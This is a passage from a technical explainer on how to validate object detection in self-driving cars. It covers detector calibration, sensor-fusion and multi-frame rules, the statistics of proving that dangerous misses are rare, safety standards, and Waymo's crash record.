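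This argument requires the images, including the new one, to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Andéol and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that the images are drawn independently from the same source. Both assumptions fail when a vehicle enters fog, because the next thousand frames will also be foggy. On the DAWN fog images, a single threshold for all weather exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of the 200 random splits that Taylor and colleagues tried.

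Separate thresholds solved that problem, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image across the four kinds of weather. But the vehicle then has to recognise fog, and the team's attempts to do this from camera images alone didn't work. If a developer splits the video frames from one drive at random into calibration and test sets, nearly identical images end up in both and the results look too good. Taylor and colleagues avoid this by keeping near-duplicates in the same set.

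Andéol and colleagues apply the method in sequence, first to choose a confidence threshold, then to add a margin around each box and a list of possible classes. They calibrated the settings on 2,500 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and tested them on another 2,500. With a 5% limit on the share of each object's area left uncovered, the boxes of a detector called DETR grew to an average of 1.06 times their original size, and the measured loss was 5.1%. When the whole object had to be inside the box to count as covered, the boxes grew to 1.58 times their original size and the loss was 4.9%.

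These results are close to the limit, as the theory predicts, but Andéol and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the method produces, only that the detector kept about 19 boxes per image. The loss they use to choose the confidence threshold also counts boxes without checking where they are, so an image of ten people would have a loss of zero at that step even if all ten boxes were around nearby trees.

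The size of the margins depends heavily on the detector. For another detector, YOLOv8x, Andéol and colleagues reported that boxes grew to about four times their size in two settings. Taylor and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the boxes grew to only 1.2 to 1.3 times their size. They think the original code misplaced the boxes when it processed several images at once, and they reproduced the large growth that way in a smaller test. The measured loss was close to 5% in both experiments. If they are right, the calibration made up for badly misplaced boxes by enlarging them until they covered the objects. A detector can therefore meet its limit on loss even when its boxes are far too large for a car to drive between them.

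A developer could apply the method to dangerous objects by using the share of them missed in each image as the loss. Images with no dangerous objects would then have a loss of zero, which can hide a complete failure. If 1 image in 50 shows a dangerous object and the detector misses every dangerous object, the average loss is only 2%. The developer should therefore calibrate only on images that contain dangerous objects, and limiting the average loss to 0.1% requires at least 999 such images. Because the limit applies to the average, the detector could still miss every dangerous object in one of these images out of 1,000 if it found them all in the rest.

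### Reporting an obstacle without naming it

A detector trained on ten classes may produce no box for a mattress in the road. A second channel can flag an object without classifying it. For example, software can use lidar to estimate the height of the road surface and flag any group of points that rises above it in the vehicle's path.

Liao and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that a vehicle should avoid colliding with objects of any class, so their safety requirement doesn't include a correct label. Similarly, when Taylor and colleagues match boxes to objects, they don't count a car labelled as a truck as a miss.

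An object's class still affects how the vehicle should respond. A channel that reports any obstacle, whatever its class, may treat a plastic bag, a cloud of exhaust or heavy spray like a block of concrete. Reporting the bag isn't a false alarm by the usual definition, because the bag is a real object, but an emergency stop for it is needless. The planner can limit such stops by braking hard for an unclassified object only if it is large enough and stays in the vehicle's path.

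The planner also needs an estimate of how the object is moving. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system detected an object where the woman was, but it treated objects of unknown class as stationary. A second channel would have helped only if the planner had predicted her path from her earlier positions.

The channel should also share as little as possible with the main detector. Cheng's two output stages share the main body of the network, so if that part loses an object, both stages probably will too. A separate channel that uses lidar geometry can catch objects that a camera-based network has never learned to recognize, although it may miss a thin object that few laser pulses hit.

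### Either sensor or both

When two sensors disagree, the system needs a rule for deciding whether an object is there. Suppose each sensor detects a real object with probability 0.90 and raises a false alarm at an empty location with probability 0.01, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Real object reported | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Either of two sensors | 0.99 | 0.0199 |
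| Both sensors | 0.81 | 0.0001 |
| At least two of three sensors | 0.972 | 0.0003 |

Compared with a single sensor, reporting an object when either of two sensors detects it cuts misses by a factor of ten but roughly doubles false alarms. Reporting it only when both detect it nearly doubles misses but almost eliminates false alarms. Reporting it when at least two of three sensors detect it reduces both misses and false alarms, but requires more hardware.

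A planner can use different rules for different responses. For example, it can slow gently when either the camera or the lidar detects something, and brake hard only when both do. But when it is too dark for the camera to work, requiring both sensors prevents hard braking just when the lidar is most needed. The rule should therefore count only the sensors that could have detected the object.

Shared errors greatly reduce the benefit of the more sensitive rule. Suppose each sensor still misses 10% of objects, but 4% of objects are always missed by both, perhaps because another car hides them. A rule that requires only one detection then finds about 95.6% of objects instead of 99%, so it misses more than four times as many as it would if the sensors' errors were independent.

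Many current systems combine the sensor data inside a network before any sensor has reported an object. Liao and colleagues (2026) evaluated such a system at an intersection in Garching, Germany, with and without data from roadside sensors. The table shows mAP for objects visible from the ego vehicle, first with ordinary IoU used to match boxes to objects and then with EC-IoU.

| Sensors | mAP with IoU | mAP with EC-IoU |
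|---|---|---|
| Vehicle camera | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| Vehicle lidar | 57.0% | 55.1% |
| Vehicle camera and lidar | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| Vehicle and roadside lidar | 67.5% | 55.8% |
| Vehicle and roadside camera and lidar | 71.1% | 68.4% |

Adding the camera to the vehicle's lidar raised both scores by about five points. Adding roadside lidar raised the ordinary score from 57.0% to 67.5%, but the EC-IoU score by less than one point. The combined system often placed objects slightly too far from the ego vehicle, an error that ordinary IoU scores the same as placing them too near. In one example, the roadside lidar removed several false alarms but made the car ahead seem farther away than it was.

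These scores show that an extra sensor can improve detection while introducing a new error in position. They are averages over all visible objects, so they don't show whether the extra sensors helped detect the most dangerous ones.

### Waiting for a second frame

A vehicle with one sensor can gather more evidence by waiting for further frames. Suppose it accepts an object only after detecting it in at least two of three consecutive frames. With a detection probability of 0.90 per frame and independent frames, the probability of accepting a real object is

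3 × 0.90² × 0.10 + 0.90³ = 0.972

and the probability of accepting a false one falls from 0.01 to

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

At ten frames per second, a location with a 1% chance of a false detection in each frame would produce about 360 false detections an hour. If the system requires detections in at least two of the latest three frames before raising an alarm, only about 7 of those false detections would trigger one.

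Waiting for more frames delays braking. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the vehicle travels 2 metres in each 0.1-second frame. Even if it detects an object in two consecutive frames, it starts braking 2 metres later than it could have after the first. If it needs the third frame, it starts 4 metres later. With the braking assumed earlier, the vehicle needs about 29 metres to stop. If an obstacle is exactly that far away at the first detection, the vehicle hits it at about 19 km/h after a 2-metre delay and at about 27 km/h after a 4-metre delay.

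Requiring detections in more than one frame can also offset the false alarms added by accepting a detection from either of two sensors. If a system accepts a detection from either sensor in each frame, then requires detections in two frames out of three, it finds 99.97% of real objects and has a false-alarm rate of 0.12%, assuming all errors are independent. Both figures are better than with one sensor and one frame.

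Errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent, because the scene changes little in a tenth of a second. A pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark wall is still hard to see in the next frame, and the shadow of a bridge still looks like an obstacle. Kaul and colleagues found a false car in nuScenes that lasted 19 seconds, so requiring confirmation over any reasonable number of frames would not have removed it.

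Suppose the detector still finds 90% of objects in any one frame, but 8% of objects are missed in every frame and only the remaining misses are random. The two-of-three rule then finds about 91.9% of objects instead of 97.2%. If half the false alarms also persist across frames, the false-alarm rate falls only to about 0.005, which is 17 times what it would be if errors were independent between frames. If all the errors persist, the rule changes neither rate, and the vehicle only gets closer to the object while waiting for more frames.

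A developer should therefore measure the rule's error rates on continuous recordings instead of calculating them from single frames. Longer intervals between frames make the evidence more independent, but the vehicle travels farther while collecting it.

Once the vehicle has accepted an object, it can apply a different rule. Liao and colleagues note that a detector can miss an object in one of several frames without harm if the tracking software still has the object on its list. Keeping a confirmed pedestrian on that list for a few missed frames protects her from brief detection failures, although the vehicle may also keep braking briefly after she has left the road.

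## How much evidence would show that dangerous misses are rare enough?

No existing benchmark can show that dangerous misses are rare enough. About one person dies for every 90 million miles driven on US roads, and the validation set of the nuScenes benchmark contains only 50 minutes of driving. Observing such rare events in road tests takes hundreds of millions of miles. A developer who wants to release a vehicle sooner has to combine a shorter test with an argument that the rest of the vehicle will catch the detector's mistakes.

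### Fifty minutes without a dangerous miss

The validation set has 150 scenes of 20 seconds each. Suppose a detector gets through all of them without a single dangerous miss. If dangerous misses occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

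λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

By the statistical rule of three, if a detector has no dangerous misses in a test of length T, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of dangerous misses is about 3/T. When T is 50 minutes, the bound is 3.6 dangerous misses an hour, or one every 17 minutes. A perfect result on nuScenes therefore can't rule out a rate of dangerous misses that no passenger would accept.

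The official death rate gives an idea of how safe a self-driving vehicle has to be. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

Most dangerous misses don't kill anyone, so the rate of dangerous misses can't be compared directly with the death rate. Suppose 1 dangerous miss in 1,000 causes a death, because the system usually detects the pedestrian in a later frame or with another sensor, or the pedestrian avoids the vehicle. To match the 2025 death rate, a vehicle could then have at most 1.1 dangerous misses per 100,000 miles. By the rule of three, showing that it meets this limit would take about 273,000 miles without a dangerous miss. At 30 mph that is 9,100 hours, or about 11,000 times the length of the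 nuScenes validation set. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and a developer would also need evidence for the real figure.

### Miles without a death

A developer can avoid guessing how many misses are fatal by counting deaths directly. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far vehicles would have to drive. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a failure and C is the desired confidence, the distance without a failure is

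n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For very rare failures, the required mileage follows from the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the 2013 rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Other claims take even longer to demonstrate. The years in this table assume 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph.

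| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate at most 1.09 per 100 million miles, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 |
| Death rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| Death rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 500 |
| Reported injury rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 161 million | 7.3 |

The second row requires about 96 deaths because halving the relative uncertainty of a count takes four times as many deaths. The last two rows allow a 20% chance that the test fails to detect a real improvement. If the death rate were only 5% lower than human drivers', the test would require 215 billion miles of driving.

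Even a vehicle twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, because it would cause an average of 1.5 deaths over that distance. If one person died, the developer would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that miles driven before a software change no longer count, at least for the planner, because a new line of code may have introduced a new failure. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. They put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours and expect society to demand a machine 1,000 times safer, with one per billion hours. They estimate that demonstrating this rate would take a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, but by the rule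 of three it would take three billion hours.

These calculations assume no prior knowledge of the vehicle, and *Driving to Safety* has drawn criticism for this. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, describes work that instead calculates how much safe driving adds to the confidence a developer already had. Its author considers this more realistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions.

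An example with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on earlier evidence. Suppose a vehicle is either ten times as safe as human drivers or half as safe, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. If earlier evidence gave a 10% chance that it was the dangerous kind, that chance falls to 1.4%. If the earlier evidence gave a 50% chance, it falls only to 11%. Earlier evidence can greatly reduce the mileage needed, but the safety claim is then no more reliable than that evidence. Strong claims also remain hard to prove, according to the same post.

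### Frames and encounters

Benchmarks count misses per frame, but the risk of a crash depends on how misses are spread over an encounter, the whole period during which an object is dangerous. Suppose a vehicle meets 1,000 pedestrians, each for 20 frames, and the detector misses them in 10% of the frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a given pedestrian in ten consecutive frames, starting from a given frame, is 1 in 10 billion. If the misses cluster, the detector may miss 100 of the pedestrians in all 20 frames.

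Clustering also reduces how much the frames can prove. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 labelled frames, roughly 40 per scene. If ρ is the correlation between errors in the same scene, a standard approximation for the number of independent frames they are worth is

6,000 / (1 + 39ρ)

If frames from the same scene are uncorrelated, finding no misses in 6,000 frames limits the miss rate to 3/6,000, or 0.05% per frame. With a correlation of 0.5, the frames are equivalent to only about 293 independent ones, and the limit is about 1%. With full correlation, they are equivalent to 150, one per scene, and the limit is 2%. Labelling 20 frames per second instead of two would give ten times as many frames but hardly any more evidence.

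A developer should therefore count encounters. Suppose that once every 1,000 miles, a vehicle meets someone it would hit if it didn't respond. To hit fewer than one such person per 100 million miles, it must fail to respond in time in fewer than 1 of every 100,000 encounters. Demonstrating this takes 300,000 separate encounters without a failure. Ordinary recordings contain few such encounters, because human drivers usually slow down long before the situation becomes urgent.

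### Judging errors by the action they cause

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a perception error matters for safety only if it makes the vehicle misjudge whether it is in danger. They define danger using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that gives the distance a vehicle has to keep from others to be able to respond properly.

One of their examples is a pedestrian standing in a residential street. If she starts walking and takes half a second to react to the car, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, she moves 25 centimetres and reaches 1 metre per second. Stopping at the same rate takes another 25 centimetres. The vehicle must therefore always be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from where she was standing. A detector that places her 10 centimetres too far away rarely changes the judgement of whether it can do so, but one that misses her entirely does.

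The size of a position error is a poor guide to its consequences. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a stopped car 150 metres ahead in its lane. The vehicle has to brake at 3 metres per second squared to avoid a collision. If the detector places the car 5 metres too near, the vehicle brakes at 3.1. If the detector places it 5 metres to the side, on the edge of the road, the vehicle doesn't brake at all. Both errors are about 3% of the distance, but the second puts the car outside the lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore propose measuring sideways position relative to the lanes.

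Like ISO, they count two kinds of error as safety problems. A safety-critical miss makes a dangerous situation seem safe, and a safety-critical ghost makes a safe one seem dangerous.

For errors that affect only comfort, the same study uses a score Q for how good an action is in a given situation. The action chosen from the sensor data may be worse than the best action by at most ε, except with a small probability δ:

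Q(real situation, chosen action) ≥ Q(real situation, best action) − ε

Judging errors this way lets engineers ignore the parked car behind the vehicle without assigning it a weight. They can also test perception on recordings after each software update, instead of driving billions of new miles. Testing on recordings relies on the vehicle's own driving having little effect on what its sensors record, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume after some adjustment of the data. The assumption is weaker for a vehicle that brakes later or follows more closely than the human drivers who made the recordings.

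The RSS definition of danger has a drawback, however, because it depends on responsibility. Under the rules, a vehicle may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't run into the road. If a child does run out and the vehicle can't stop, the vehicle isn't to blame. The target of 10⁻⁹ per hour covers only accidents the vehicle is to blame for, whereas the official death rate includes everyone killed. The dependability engineers' definition of safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences, doesn't depend on blame either.

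### How redundancy cuts the test burden

Several independent perception systems can be much safer together than any one of them alone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three subsystems that use different technologies, with the vehicle treating a situation as dangerous when at least two of them detect danger. The vehicle then misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it.

Suppose each subsystem has a probability p of a dangerous miss in an hour of driving. If their failures are independent, each pair fails together with probability p². There are three pairs, so the probability that at least two subsystems fail is at most 3p². The exact figure is 3p² − 2p³, because adding the probabilities for the three pairs counts a failure of all three subsystems three times. If p is 0.1, this gives 0.028, which is consistent with the recall of 0.972 calculated earlier for two detections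 out of three.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume only that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would, which changes the bound to 3cp². Ghosts have the same bound, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp². With c = 1 and a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, p must be about 0.000013 for each subsystem. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 232,000 hours of recordings without an error, or 7 million miles at 30 mph. Testing the combined system directly would take three billion hours.

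### How shared failures undo it

The saving disappears if even a small share of failures have a common cause. Let β be the fraction of each subsystem's misses that affect all three at once. The combined miss rate is then about

βp + 3 × [(1 − β) × p]²

and the first term soon dominates. This table uses p = 0.00001.

| Share of misses common to all three | Combined misses per hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
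| 0.01% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

If 1 miss in 100 is shared, the combined system is more than 300 times worse than it would be if the subsystems failed independently. The factor c is about β/p, where β is the share of failures the subsystems have in common, so here c is 1,000. Improving the individual subsystems lowers p and therefore raises c, unless β falls in proportion.

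Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend near-independence by describing how the sensors fail. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect ones that aren't there. They add that a subsystem affected by fog will make the vehicle drive slowly, so an emergency stop does little harm.

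This is a good argument about weather, but it doesn't cover other causes that can make the subsystems fail together, such as a van that hides a pedestrian from every sensor, or a flaw in a map or training set that all the subsystems share.

Testing each subsystem separately can't show that shared failures are rare enough. After 232,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of shared failures is the same as the bound on each subsystem's own failure rate, so every failure could still be shared. An engineer could instead collect dangers that the camera missed and check whether the other two subsystems caught them. If they caught all of 1,000 such dangers, the 95% upper bound on β, the fraction of failures that are shared, would be 0.3%, which still allows a combined miss rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 camera misses. If the camera misses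 a danger once in 100,000 hours, collecting that many would take three billion hours, as many as testing the whole system would take.

Redundancy is still worth having, because even with a β of 10% the combined system misses a tenth as many dangers as a single subsystem. Engineers can also provoke shared failures, for example by testing all three subsystems with hidden pedestrians. But the shorter test is valid only if the engineers have good reasons, apart from the test, to believe that shared failures are extremely rare.

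### What the standards require

The main standards require a documented argument for safety, not a minimum detection score. ISO 21448, which covers harm caused by systems that haven't malfunctioned, starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways the vehicle's behaviour could hurt someone, then look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that could lead to that behaviour. For the hazard "the vehicle keeps driving towards a pedestrian", one triggering condition is a large flat object hiding the pedestrian's outline.

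The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers can test known hazardous scenarios individually and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to search for unknown ones, for example by driving on public roads or varying conditions at random in simulation. The developer also sets validation targets, such as a number of test hours, for showing that the system meets its acceptance criterion. The rule of three is one way to calculate such a target.

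UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centres on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. The standard doesn't prescribe a mileage or a miss rate. It requires an independent assessment and requires the developer to keep checking after release whether the argument's assumptions still hold. For example, if the case assumes that lidar catches 99% of the pedestrians the camera misses, the developer has to monitor that figure and revise the case if it turns out to be 90%.

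ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the same approach to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Much of the evidence has to come from the trained network's data and tests, because engineers can't check the network by reading its code. The developer derives requirements for the network from the vehicle's safety requirements, and has to show that the training and test data cover the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. For the pedestrian with the plywood, that means checking whether the data include people carrying large objects, then testing how the detector responds to them.

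Scenario tests provide much of the evidence in a safety case because they replace miles of uneventful driving with dangerous encounters. The expected crash rate is

Σ (how often scenario i occurs × how often the vehicle fails in it) + crashes in scenarios not on the list

Suppose a cyclist without lights crosses the vehicle's path once every 20,000 miles. If the vehicle avoids the cyclist in all of 3,000 realistic and varied tests, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate in that scenario is at most 1 in 1,000, or one collision every 20 million miles. Observing 3,000 such encounters on the road would take about 60 million miles of driving.

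The last term of the formula is the weak point, since testing listed scenarios reveals nothing about unlisted ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also object that developers may tune a system to pass the listed tests, and that passing them is weak evidence about similar scenarios. They are equally sceptical of simulation. A simulator may accurately reproduce one planner's crash rate, but another planner may do something odd once in 100 million times that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers don't react as real ones would, the simulator won't show the resulting crashes.

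A safety case also depends on the people who write it, usually the developer's own engineers, who have an interest in releasing the product. But unlike a score, it lets someone outside the company identify which claim lacks evidence. For example, a reviewer of Uber's test programme could have asked what would happen when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and the answer would have exposed the fault that contributed to the crash in Tempe.

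### Crash statistics from Waymo's fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. That is close to 275 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's lowest estimate of the distance needed to assess the risk of deaths. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
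|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true average could be as high as 8.8, but that would still be 85% below the human figure, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

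Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where it drives most. Both rates count vehicles involved in crashes, which avoids the common mistake of counting vehicles in one rate and crashes in the other. A collision between two human-driven cars is one crash but involves two vehicles.

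Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police, so it raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbags are not corrected this way.

The human figures still include drunk drivers and old cars, and the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. According to Waymo, a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in cars from 2018 to 2021. This suggests that having newer cars doesn't account for most of the benefit, but Waymo helped with that study as well.

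*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates question whether the figures are complete. One gap is that Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2025 national rate, human drivers would have caused about 3 deaths over 271.3 million miles. Comparing Waymo with that rate would also be unfair, because the rate includes freeways and rural roads. However, Waymo publishes the data behind its figures, so critics can repeat the calculations with other assumptions.

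The results support the view that an automated vehicle can cause fewer injuries than human drivers on city streets, but they came after release, with passengers on board. Kalra and Paddock had predicted that developers couldn't drive enough miles before release and suggested pilot programmes as an intermediate step. Waymo says its crash statistics don't establish whether a vehicle is safe enough to release, and that it relies on its safety case for that.

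### Why the fleet's record doesn't isolate its detector

Waymo's figures reflect the whole vehicle, its remote assistance staff and the streets where it operates. A cautious planner can compensate for a mediocre detector by slowing down wherever the detector performs badly. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the figures include some that other drivers caused.

The breakdown by crash type gives only hints about perception. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians and 9 with cyclists, compared with an expected 93 and 65 for human drivers. Vehicles that often failed to detect people would be unlikely to do so well. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. These made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. Needless braking could be part of the reason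 but, as with Uber's test vehicles, the figures don't show how often it contributed to crashes.

The record also combines many versions of the software. Suppose Waymo installs a new detector and drives 12 million miles with it in a month. Waymo would expect about 8 injury crashes at the current rate and 16 if the detector doubled the risk, but 12 crashes would not be unusual in either case. Serious injuries are so rare that the expected number would be about 0.1 at the current rate, or 0.3 if the risk doubled.

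A developer can learn more from misses that didn't lead to a crash. When a pedestrian first appears on the object list at 10 metres, software can trace her path back through the recording and find the earlier frames in which the detector should have reported her. Late detections are far more common than crashes, so they can reveal a worse detector within days. However, this method can't find someone whom every sensor missed and the vehicle happened not to hit.
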